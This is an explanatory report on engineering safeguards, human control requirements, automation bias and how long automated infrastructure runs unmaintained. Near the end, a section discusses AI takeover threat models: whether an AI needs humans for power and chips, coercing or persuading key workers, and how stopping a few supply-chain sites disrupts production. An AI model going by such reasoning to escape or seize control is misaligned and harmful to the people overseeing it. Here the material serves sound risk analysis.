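Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) says the solutions should include engineering changes, "not just cyber controls". For the solvent vessel, the owner would assume that an intruder controls every computer on the site. A plate in the steam pipe, with a small hole in it, could limit the heat enough that even a fully open valve couldn't burst the vessel. A pressure switch wired directly to the second steam valve would also work. Neither has a network connection, so an intruder couldn't disable them through software. However, the plate would make the vessel take longer to heat up every time.

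Public evidence for the method comes mostly from the laboratory that developed it. Oberhaus calls the first trial, with the utility Florida Power and Light, a success that changed how the company ran its digital systems, but gives no measurements. In a later project with a natural gas company, the team narrowed the threat from thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. Even without a controlled study, this plausibly helps, because a company can afford to protect a handful of stations properly.

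The laboratory has carried out more than 35 of these projects, and 11 companies have licensed the method. Federal funding since 2018 exceeds $40 million, or over $1 million per project, although some of it probably paid for other work. A village waterworks is unlikely to get a project like this, but it could still afford a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the tank is full.

The method also depends on people thinking of the right disasters. Utilities knew about the hazard behind Aurora for years before many of them considered that someone might cause it on purpose.

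### What these devices cannot stop

Most protective devices work by stopping something, so they help little when stopping causes the harm. If an intruder pushed the vessel past 14 bar, the SIS could work perfectly and the plant would still lose the afternoon's production. At Braham, the harm was that the well stopped. Some processes are also unsafe when they stop. HSE gives the example of reactions that need emergency cooling, and the German blast furnace may have been another case.

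These devices also do little to prevent waste. A relief valve responds to pressure regardless of what is in the vessel, so software could hold a steady 10 bar and still ruin every batch with the wrong mixture. In the example office, a remote commander could heat empty floors all weekend without triggering the boiler's cut-out.

Commands that stay within the permitted limits can still damage equipment. Each start of a large electric motor heats its windings and strains its shaft, so frequent starts can wear it out early even though every start is allowed. An owner can add a timer that limits the number of starts per hour, but only after someone recognises the problem.

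If owners set every limit more tightly, they would lose some useful operation and have more false alarms. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that safety equipment already stops plants by mistake when a component fails in the safe direction. A tighter limit also leaves less room for normal variation. Similarly, a timer that protects the village pump from too many starts on an ordinary day could keep it switched off during a fire.

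## Where controls stay analog or a person must act by rule

Software can't override the float switch that cuts power to the village pump, because the owner wanted it that way. Elsewhere, a person has to act because the law requires it, because nobody has paid to replace old equipment, or because no machine does the job well. These cases can look the same from outside, since someone turns a handle in all of them, but each would end for a different reason.

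| Why software doesn't do it | Example | What would change it | How long that might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Two pilots in an airliner | A regulator rewrites the rule | Years of argument, then a single day |
| Deliberate safety design | Hardwired shutdown of a reactor | The owner installs a digital system, usually with a regulator's consent | Several years per plant |
| Cost of replacement | Old air traffic control equipment | Someone pays, or the spare parts run out | Years, site by site |
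| No machine does it well | Fitting a pump seal | Better robots | Nobody knows |

A human step often exists for several of these reasons, so removing one may not eliminate the step. For example, if US regulators dropped the rule that generally requires two-person crews on freight trains, someone would still have to connect the brake hoses.

### Nuclear power plants

In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the fuel. Four separate sets of sensors measure quantities such as pressure and temperature. If readings from two of the four sets pass a limit, relays cut the current to the magnets, the rods drop into the core within a few seconds, and the chain reaction stops. In many older US plants this whole system is analog and hardwired, so no remote command can alter it.

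In January 2003, a computer worm crashed a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for nearly five hours, but the analog gauges kept working. The reactor was already shut down, so this was a mild test of the gauges.

Hardwired equipment can still fail. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, an automatic signal failed to open either of the two breakers that should have cut the current to the magnets. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The manual switch worked because it also powered a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use.

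Owners are gradually replacing analog protection systems with digital ones, because analog spare parts are getting scarce and technicians have to test the old equipment by hand. Oconee in South Carolina was the first US plant to install a fully digital protection system, in 2011. Identical programs can fail together, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, expects owners to show that the plant could cope if all four channels failed at once. Owners often add a backup that works differently. The rules also change slowly. The regulations still cited the 1991 edition of a safety-system standard when NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition.

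The law also sets a minimum crew size. A site with one running reactor must have at least two operators and two senior operators on duty, and a licence holder must be at the controls at all times. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the four posts require about 17 licence holders, not counting cover for holidays.

NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) says existing US regulations do not let a nuclear plant change its output automatically in response to outside instructions. Grid operator PJM's control program can adjust a gas plant every two seconds, but a licensed operator must make any change at a nuclear plant. Reactor power is therefore at level 1 of remote control at most.

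Requiring the same number of operators at every reactor, whatever its size, would make very small reactors too expensive. A microreactor produces 20 megawatts or less, and a large modern reactor produces about 60 times as much, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*. If each microreactor needed four operators on duty, 60 of them on separate sites would need 240 people to match the output of one large plant operated by four people.

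Newer rules therefore base staffing on what operators are needed to do. Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). It introduced "generally licensed" operators, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). These operators are licensed as a class rather than applying individually.

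Part 57, which the NRC proposed in May 2026 for microreactors and similar plants, goes further. It asks whether the plant would stay within a radiation dose limit if its operators did nothing:

- If operators would have to act, the NRC would license each of them individually and require a medical examination.
- If they would not, the plant could use generally licensed operators. Its owner would train and examine them, and they would need no medical examination.

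In either case, an NRC-approved staffing plan would replace the fixed crew numbers, and operators would still need a way to shut the reactor down immediately by hand. The plant could follow outside signals if automatic protection or an attentive operator kept it safe. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* also lists remote and autonomous operation among the options applicants could request, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

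None of this had removed the staff from any control room by late 2026. An executive order required a final version of Part 57 by 23 November, but the rule was still a proposal at the end of October. The first major change to reactor rules under that order was narrower and dealt with reusing government test data, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026). No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the NRC proposed Part 57. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed more flexible licensing of control-room staff at existing plants.

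Changing the staffing rules would not eliminate the manual work either. A large US reactor shuts down to refuel every 18 to 24 months, and its owner typically brings in about a thousand extra workers to inspect and repair equipment that nobody can reach while the reactor is running.

### Two pilots and a voice on the radio

Airliners fly with two pilots, even though the autopilot flies most of the journey and can land in thick fog. Some small aircraft have a button that makes the computer choose an airport and land there.

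Manufacturers want to let one pilot handle the cruise alone while the other sleeps, according to a report for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. EASA had been studying the idea since 2021, as Flying's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* explains. In 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as two pilots at the controls. EASA named five problems:

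- detecting that the lone pilot has become incapacitated
- fatigue and drowsiness
- sleep inertia, the grogginess of someone who has just woken up
- the loss of cross-checks between two pilots
- physiological needs, such as going to the toilet

This falls short of finding the idea dangerous, but in aviation those who want a change must prove their case. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency will reconsider only after manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpits" that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an autonomous backup. Flying the whole journey with one pilot is even further off.

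Air traffic controllers can't steer an aircraft themselves. They speak instructions to a pilot, who repeats them and then carries them out, usually by setting the autopilot. Text messages have replaced some of the talking, especially over oceans, but a pilot still has to accept them. Someone who took over every screen in a control centre could mislead pilots but not steer their aircraft.

Much of the equipment behind those conversations is old because replacing it is expensive and has to be done without stopping the service. GAO reported in 2024 that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially so. Some facilities still used floppy disks and paper strips in 2025. That April, controllers handling flights into Newark lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds. Congress then approved $12.5 billion for modernisation.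 The new equipment should fail less often, but controllers will still talk to pilots.

### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships, which must also comply with the existing safety convention, SOLAS (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). It took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026), so each country still decides what to allow on ships flying its flag.

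The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships covers remotely operated and autonomous ships even when they have crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated yet, though more are being tested. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

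On many cargo ships the engine room already runs unattended at night, but an alarm can wake an engineer sleeping a few decks away. If a fuel pump fails on a ship without a crew in the middle of the Pacific, nobody can drive out to it as they would to a lift station in Plymouth. Such a ship would need either far more reliable machinery or a spare of almost everything.

### Padlocks and second people

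Lockout rules make workers isolate a machine by hand before they reach into it. Suppose a conveyor in the book warehouse jams so badly that someone has to remove a guard. Pressing the stop button is not enough. As J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* explains, the US workplace regulator, OSHA, requires a device that "physically prevents the transmission or release of energy", and it does not count buttons and selector switches. So the worker:

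1. opens the conveyor's main power switch
2. fastens it open with a personal padlock and keeps the key
3. releases any stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised weight
4. presses the start button to check that nothing moves

When three people work on a conveyor, OSHA's lockout rule requires three padlocks, one for each person. No command from anywhere, even a well-meant one from the control room, can start the motor until the last padlock comes off. OSHA estimates that the rule prevents 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year in the United States, though this estimate is old and comes from the agency that issued the rule.

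OSHA's lockout rule already has an exception for minor servicing, and in 2019 the agency asked for evidence on whether computer-based controls could safely replace physical isolation for some jobs. Better robots could also make the rule irrelevant, because it protects employees, and a robot clearing a jam with nobody nearby would need no padlock.

A two-person rule requires two people to take part in an action so that one mistaken or malicious person can't complete it alone. Banks use it for vaults. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane into a mountain, killing himself and the 149 other people aboard. EASA then recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times, but a year later it let airlines decide after assessing the risks. The proposal to let one pilot sleep would leave the other alone for hours, much longer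 than the toilet breaks that were the earlier concern.

The US military applies a two-person rule to its nuclear weapons. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn switches that are too far apart for one person to operate at the same time. The rule covers only carrying out an order, so a US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement.

Some governments have also promised to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined the US in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join the 2022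 joint statement or the 2024 one.

The 2022 commitments cover the information that reaches a leader, whereas the Biden-Xi commitment mentions only the decision. Under that wording, software could sort the sensor data, identify an attack and recommend a response, as long as a human made the decision. A later government can drop these policies without changing any hardware, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone is following them.

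### When the required person is not a real check

Someone who can see only a computer's display can check little more than whether its readings agree with each other. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A panel light had gone out when the system sent the command to close the valve, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The licensed crew, believing that the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency cooling. Water escaped for more than two hours before a newly arrived supervisor had someone shut a second valve, and by then the core was badly damaged.

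Too many warnings can be as bad as a misleading one. Before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. HSE found that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. A widely used industry guideline suggests no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a disturbance at a plant.

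People also tend to accept a computer's advice even when they could check it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer that pointed out problems. When the computer failed to mention a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

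Licensed operators have more experience than students, but experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

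These rates make a large difference to how much an approval step is worth. Suppose a program proposes a harmful command once in every 1,000. The results depend on what the person approving it can see:

| Person who approves the command | Harmful commands stopped | Harmful commands that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a separate gauge and catches nine in ten | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Follows the computer as often as the students did | 35% | About 1 in 1,500 |
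| Sees only a display that an intruder has falsified | Close to none | About 1 in 1,000 |

An operator's access to independent information matters more than the operator's job title, and getting that information can be as simple as looking at the water tower. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had time to think and information that the computer did not control. He reported a false alarm. By his own account, he doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing.

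Human judgement is not always better than the computer's, though. In 2002, above Überlingen in Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while the plane's collision-warning computer signalled them to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and hit a cargo plane, and 71 people died. Pilots now have clear instructions to follow the computer when it conflicts with a controller.

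Better software may also make the person checking it less alert, because faults become rarer. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports counter this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so screeners find something more often.

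Operators at large US reactors practise rare emergencies in a full simulator of their control room. The NRC expects some of the small reactors covered by its proposed Part 57 to run for very long periods without anyone having to control them by hand. Owners would have to keep their operators proficient, but the proposal would not require a full simulator.

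## How long automated infrastructure runs without maintenance

Most equipment that software can command still needs fuel, inspections and new parts, even a reactor that runs for years without anyone at the controls. Suppose people everywhere stopped coming to work but every program kept its existing access. At first, pumps would still accept setpoints, and breakers would still open and close. This section considers how long that would last.

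An estimate of how long a system will run without maintenance is the shortest time until something runs out or breaks, either in the system itself or in anything it depends on, such as its electricity supply.

### What runs out first

Without bulldozer drivers, a coal power plant with almost four months of coal may have only about a day's worth that it can burn. In September 2026, US plants that burn bituminous coal had enough for 114 days on average, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). But most of that coal lies in outdoor piles, and bulldozers push it onto a conveyor that fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers hold enough for 8 to 24 hours or a little more, according to *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a light-hearted column by Una, an engineer who had spent months in power plant control rooms.

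A waterworks' chlorine stock doesn't determine how long it can run if its power runs out first. Suppose a full chlorine tank lasts four weeks. Washington State's pandemic advice to water utilities used reordering at 25% of capacity as its example of normal practice. A works that does this has between one and four weeks of chlorine left on any given day. But if the grid fails and the standby generator has a day's fuel, the pumps stop after a day with most of the chlorine still in the tank.

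So a great deal depends on the grid. Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours of everyone leaving, and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within 24 hours. Una's estimates for separate types of plant ranged from hours to weeks:

| Type of plant | Una's estimate of unattended running time | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | Unanswered alarms or empty bunkers |
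| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

These are informed guesses, and they are about two decades old. Coal then supplied 51% of US electricity, compared with about 20% in the newer figures that *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) uses. Una also assumed that control rooms would be empty and that nothing would replace the operators. Coal plants had a critical alarm every one to three hours, and software that still had access to the controls might deal with many of these. It could also cut off customers to match the shrinking supply. Nobody has tested this, but the grid would then probably last longer than a day, perhaps shrinking to patches around hydroelectric plants, wind farms and gas plants with good pipeline pressure.

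### Intervals between visits

Where supplies don't run out, how often equipment needs attention varies widely. *Society's Resilience* provides the table's figures for gas wells and solar equipment, and EIA (2019) provides the refuelling interval. The other figures reflect common industry practice.

| Job | Usual interval | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the oil in a diesel generator | About 250 running hours | The engine wears quickly and may seize |
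| Replacing ventilation filters | 3 to 12 months | Less air gets through |
| Servicing a wind turbine | 6 to 12 months | Parts wear until a fault stops it |
| Maintaining a gas well | About a year | Output may fall |
| Refuelling a US reactor | 18 to 24 months | Output declines until the reactor shuts down |
| Greasing an industrial robot's joints | About 3 years | The gears wear and the arm loses accuracy |
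| Cutting trees near local power lines | 3 to 5 years | Branches touch the wires |
| Replacing a solar inverter | 10 to 15 years | The panels' output can't reach the grid |
| Replacing solar panels | 25 to 30 years | Output slowly declines |

Missing one of these dates rarely stops anything at once, because manufacturers leave a margin. A filter that is a month overdue lets less air through. But the effects can be sudden. In August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees within about 40 minutes, which helped start a blackout that affected some 50 million people. US rules now require companies to inspect vegetation near major lines every year.

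Equipment also needs repairs between scheduled visits. A 2016 study of about 350 offshore wind turbines by Carroll, McDonald and McMillan found that each needed roughly eight unplanned repairs a year, most of them minor. A turbine due for service once a year may therefore need a technician every six or seven weeks.

### A thousand machines in the first month

Engineers describe such faults with the mean time between failures, the total running time of a group of machines divided by the number of failures. Suppose a company has 1,000 independent machines, each with a mean time between failures of 50,000 hours. Over a 30-day month (720 hours), it should expect:

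1,000 × 720 ÷ 50,000 = 14.4 failures

A machine that fails on average once every 50,000 hours (5.7 years) might run for years without failing, but a thousand of them would have a failure about every 50 hours.

If nobody repairs a group of 1,000 machines and their failure rate stays constant, about 986 still work after a month, 839 after a year and 496 after four years. The failure rate usually rises as machines wear out, so the later figures are likely too high.

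The effect of these failures depends on how the machines are connected. If the process needs all 1,000, it will stop after about two days on average. If any 900 of the same machines are enough, it can continue for about seven months.

### Spares and shared weaknesses

A spare generator can make a site more likely to keep its power through a long blackout. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* (Marqusee and Jenket, 2020) found that a single well-maintained generator had only an 80% chance of supplying power throughout a two-week blackout. If one generator is enough for the site and failures are independent, two give a 96% chance and three give 99.2%.

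The benefit shrinks if the blackout continues and nobody repairs anything. At a steady failure rate, one generator has a 41% chance of lasting eight weeks. With three generators, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 79%, about the same as the chance that a single generator lasts two weeks.

Shared dependencies can undo much of the benefit of redundancy. If all the generators draw from one fuel tank, and that fuel has a 5% chance of being contaminated, even a hundred generators can't give the site more than a 95% chance of keeping power. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded generators and switchgear together, leaving only one of 13 emergency generators able to supply power.

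Many standby generators are also unsuitable for long use. The usual emergency type is rated for at most 200 hours a year, or just over eight days, according to TechTarget's *Data center backup generators for mission-critical loads*. *Society's Resilience* puts the life of a standby generator at 10,000 to 30,000 running hours. Continuous running would use that up in 1.1 to 3.4 years, even with regular oil changes and unlimited fuel.

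### Data centres

Most data centres rely on diesel generators when the grid fails, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Data centres commonly store a day or two of fuel, so one cut off from both the grid and fuel deliveries would probably run out of electricity long before many of its computers broke.

The computers fail steadily, however. At Backblaze, a storage company that publishes its failure records, about 1.6% of hard drives failed in 2024. AI chips seem to fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of them. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a different chip, about 9% of the chips would be lost per year, but some probably needed only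 a restart.

Meta's training run was close to the chain with 1,000 links, because one failed chip could interrupt the whole job. Software usually restarted the job without much help, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. A data centre that handles users' questions is more like the process that needs any 900 of its machines. If one computer stops, software sends its questions to another, and the broken one can stay in its rack.

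In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel cylinder filled with nitrogen and lowered it to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, where no technician could reach them. Over about two years, six of the servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. The underwater failure rate was about an eighth of the rate on land, though both groups had few failures. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than air, and the absence of people bumping into equipment both helped. The cylinder still depended on a cable from the shore for its electricity.

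### Machines designed for neglect

Some machines run for years because their designers knew nobody would service them. Communications satellites carry duplicate electronics and often have a design life of about 15 years. Many stop being useful when they run out of fuel to hold their position. Voyager 1, a space probe launched in 1977, developed a faulty memory chip in 2023. Engineers could not replace it, but over five months they moved the affected software to other parts of the memory. Remote control can extend a machine's life this way as long as some working hardware remains to take over.

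At sea, weather buoys typically need a visit from a ship every year or two. Argo floats, which measure ocean temperature and saltiness, get none. Every ten days, a float sinks to about 2,000 metres and then pumps oil into an outer bladder, which makes it rise. It reports by satellite and repeats the cycle, usually for four or five years, until its battery runs out. There are about 4,000 floats, so a few failures leave only a small gap in the data.

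Small hydroelectric plants are the closest equivalent on land. The river supplies their energy, and the turbine has few moving parts. Many have no staff on site. Their weak point is often the screen that keeps debris out of the turbine, because autumn leaves can block it in a day. Some owners install a mechanical rake or a sloping screen that the water washes clean, and can then leave the plant alone for weeks.

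These machines do one job, use little power and need few outside supplies. A refinery or chip plant would be hard to design this way because it has to take in material and send out products every day.

### When staff stayed away

The New York and PJM grids kept working during the 2020 pandemic with isolated teams of staff, although the pandemic is sometimes taken as proof that a grid can run with hardly any people. New York's grid operator, NYISO, moved 37 volunteers into trailers at its two control centres for eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). Thirty-one were grid operators, and the others were managers, caterers and maintenance staff. PJM isolated a group of its dispatchers for 11 weeks, according to *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022), and did so again the following winter.

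But those volunteers only ran the control rooms, while thousands of others continued to maintain the power plants and lines. *2020 in Review*, published by PJM, reports that about 90% of PJM's own staff worked remotely that year, while the utilities' crews went out in tornadoes and hurricanes. Australia exempted critical workers from travel restrictions so they could reach generators. Chen and colleagues also report that power companies in PJM's area postponed maintenance or split it into shorter jobs, and had few spare parts because they relied on just-in-time deliveries. The pandemic showed that control room staff can work in isolation for months, and that some maintenance can wait.

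Strikes and lockouts remove more of the hands-on workers. In July 2012 Con Edison, which supplies electricity to New York City, locked out about 8,500 employees for almost four weeks. Some 5,000 managers did the urgent work, and the company postponed routine jobs such as reading meters. Most customers kept their power. This is good evidence that a utility can run for about a month with far fewer workers, but the managers were still repairing cables during that time.

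Estimates of how many staff a plant needs can also be too pessimistic. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) cites an estimate that a refinery would have to shut down if it lost 30% of its staff. That year, thousands of workers went on strike at US refineries, and most of the plants kept running with managers and other replacements. One, in Martinez, California, shut down, although part of it was already closed for maintenance. The 30% figure may still be right when an owner can't replace the missing workers, because the strike didn't test that case.

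Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, is a better example of what happens when everyone leaves. The plant stored organic peroxides, which can catch fire if they get too warm. In August 2017, floodwater from Hurricane Harvey knocked out its power and backup generators. Workers moved the chemicals into refrigerated trailers, but the flood threatened those too, and the last workers left on 29 August. The first trailer burned two days later, and two more burned the day after that. On 3 September the authorities deliberately burned the other six. The plant failed quickly because it needed constant cooling and one flood disabled the mains supply, the generators and eventually the trailers.

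### Would an AI need people to keep it running?

An AI system runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and replacement, so it depends on much of the infrastructure in this section. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would therefore also destroy itself. People run the power grid and make its spare parts. They also make the chips, which the group says last about five to seven years. Chipmaking requires expertise that engineers often pass on through apprenticeship rather than in writing.

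The group considers several ways around this. An AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it would be risking its survival unless it practised first, and people would probably notice it practising chip manufacture. It might force or persuade the workers it needs to help, but there are many of them, living all over the world. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, and an AI without such goals might not care whether it survived.

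Electricity seems a stronger basis for this argument than chips. Even if a data centre started with 100,000 chips and lost 9% a year, it would still have about 62,000 after five years. An AI that needed only a few racks could use the rest as spares. A small site with its own solar panels and batteries might keep some computers running for years, until an inverter or a cooling pump failed. But it could not make new chips, so it would eventually shut down.

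*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) uses a stricter test. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings, mine quartz, make chips and build more robots. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks one might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

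The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra, he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their hands, energy use and reliability are also far from good enough, and that going from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. The *RoboDojo* tests partly support Cotra, since people could do every task with the same arms that the programs controlled badly. But those tests lasted minutes, so they can't show how often the arms would break down over a year of mining or climbing poles.

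Cotra and Lee both think an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces long before robots can do everything, so people could do the physical work with little expertise. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, whereas Lee says it would take tens of millions, because the jobs are in so many different places. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be on site.

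The number of people needed for repairs depends heavily on how often the robots break down. Suppose there are a million robots, each repair takes a person two hours, and people work 40 hours a week. Not counting travel, repairs would take 50,000 people if each robot broke down once a week, but fewer than 1,000 if each broke down once a year. Robots that could repair each other would need no people for repairs, provided someone or something kept making the parts.

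Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole chain, from mines to power plants, and track how the number changes. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take control might need to coerce or persuade only a small group, well before it could manage without people.

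## Using remote control to disrupt and to build

An AI system depends on a chain of mines, chip factories and power plants that all have to keep working, so a single failure is enough to stop the chain. Remote control of a few machines is therefore more useful for disrupting production than for making something, although spare capacity, stocks and repairs reduce the difference.

### A chain of twenty steps

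Suppose the village's pump takes 20 steps to make, from mining the ore to packing the finished pump. At each step, 95% of the sites that do the work are fully automated. Someone who picks one site at random for each step has this chance of finding all 20 automated:

0.95 to the power of 20 ≈ 36%

To raise that to 90%, about 99.5% of the sites at each step would have to be automated.

Now suppose someone wants to prevent the pump from being made and can stop only 10% of the sites. The chance that the chain includes at least one of those sites is:

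1 − (0.9 to the power of 20) ≈ 88%

Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a job that is hard for robots at one site is usually hard for them everywhere. If no site has a machine that can fit the pump's seal, the chance of making the pump without people is zero, however automated the other 19 steps are.

The model also leaves out substitutes, which can help either side. If a builder can choose from three sites at each step instead of taking one at random, the chance of finding an automated one for all 20 steps rises above 99%. If the pump maker has two suppliers for every step, an intruder has to stop both suppliers of the same step, and the intruder's chance of success falls from 88% to about 18%.

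Stocks and repair times matter just as much, because customers run short only if the repair takes longer than the stock lasts. When Braham's well stopped, residents still had water from the tower.

A real supply chain can slow down without stopping when it loses one supplier, as happened to the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) after a fire at a major supplier. In the quarter to June 2026, the company sold 9.2% fewer vehicles to dealers than a year earlier. JLR (2026) attributes the drop to the fire, the conflict in the Middle East and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

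### Companies that stopped their own machines

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had stopped production completely the previous autumn, without a fire. After intruders got into its internal computers in late August 2025, JLR first shut down all its systems worldwide, according to JLR (2025). Its chief executive later called this "the production shutdown we initiated" in *JAGUAR LAND ROVER AUTOMOTIVE PLC ANNOUNCES INVESTOR DAY 2026* (2026). The factories began a phased restart on 8 October, after about five weeks, and were back to normal by mid-November.

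A car factory can have working robots and still be unable to make cars if its other computer systems fail. It typically relies on these to order parts, set the order in which versions are built and send finished cars to dealers.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the cost was lost output at JLR and its suppliers. The Centre modelled this figure before the recovery was complete and gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Its estimate is about ten times the £196 million in direct cyber costs that JLR reported for the quarter.

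JLR's profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million in the year to March 2026. This fall is a worse measure of the damage because JLR (2026) also attributes it to US tariffs and difficult conditions in China.

The US company Colonial Pipeline made a similar choice on 7 May 2021, when it discovered ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Staff shut down the whole pipeline in about 15 minutes. The pipeline was roughly 5,500 miles (8,900 kilometres) long and carried 45% of the East Coast's fuel (Transport Topics, *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*). The shutdown lasted six days and led to panic buying, and many filling stations in the Southeast ran out of fuel (KVIA, *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack*). Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, most of which the US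 Justice Department recovered (Tucker and Fox, 2021, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*).

Colonial said that it shut its pipeline down as a precaution after the ransomware attack, and that it had found no evidence that the intruders reached the pipeline's controls. But people often cite the incident as an attack on industrial equipment. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, writes for example that the ransomware attacked the company's "computerised equipment".

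Drivers probably made the shortage much worse by filling up early. Losing 45% of the supply for six days removes about 2.7 days' worth of fuel. Suppose the average car has a 50-litre tank that is half full and uses five litres a day. Each driver who fills up early buys five days' worth of fuel. If just over half of all drivers do this, they take as much fuel from the filling stations as the shutdown did.

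The remote-control scale is little help in predicting stoppages like these. Colonial might have turned off all the pumps on its pipeline even if every one had been at level 1. A list of actuators therefore understates how much an intruder can disrupt, because owners also stop machines that the intruder can't command. But owners who choose to stop can also choose how to restart. Colonial ran one of its lines under manual control while its main lines were still shut.

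### Sixteen hours or two and a half years

How long a disruption lasts depends largely on whether the equipment survives. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people in less than 90 seconds (Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*). It wasn't an attack; a 49-member expert panel found many interacting technical causes (ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026)).

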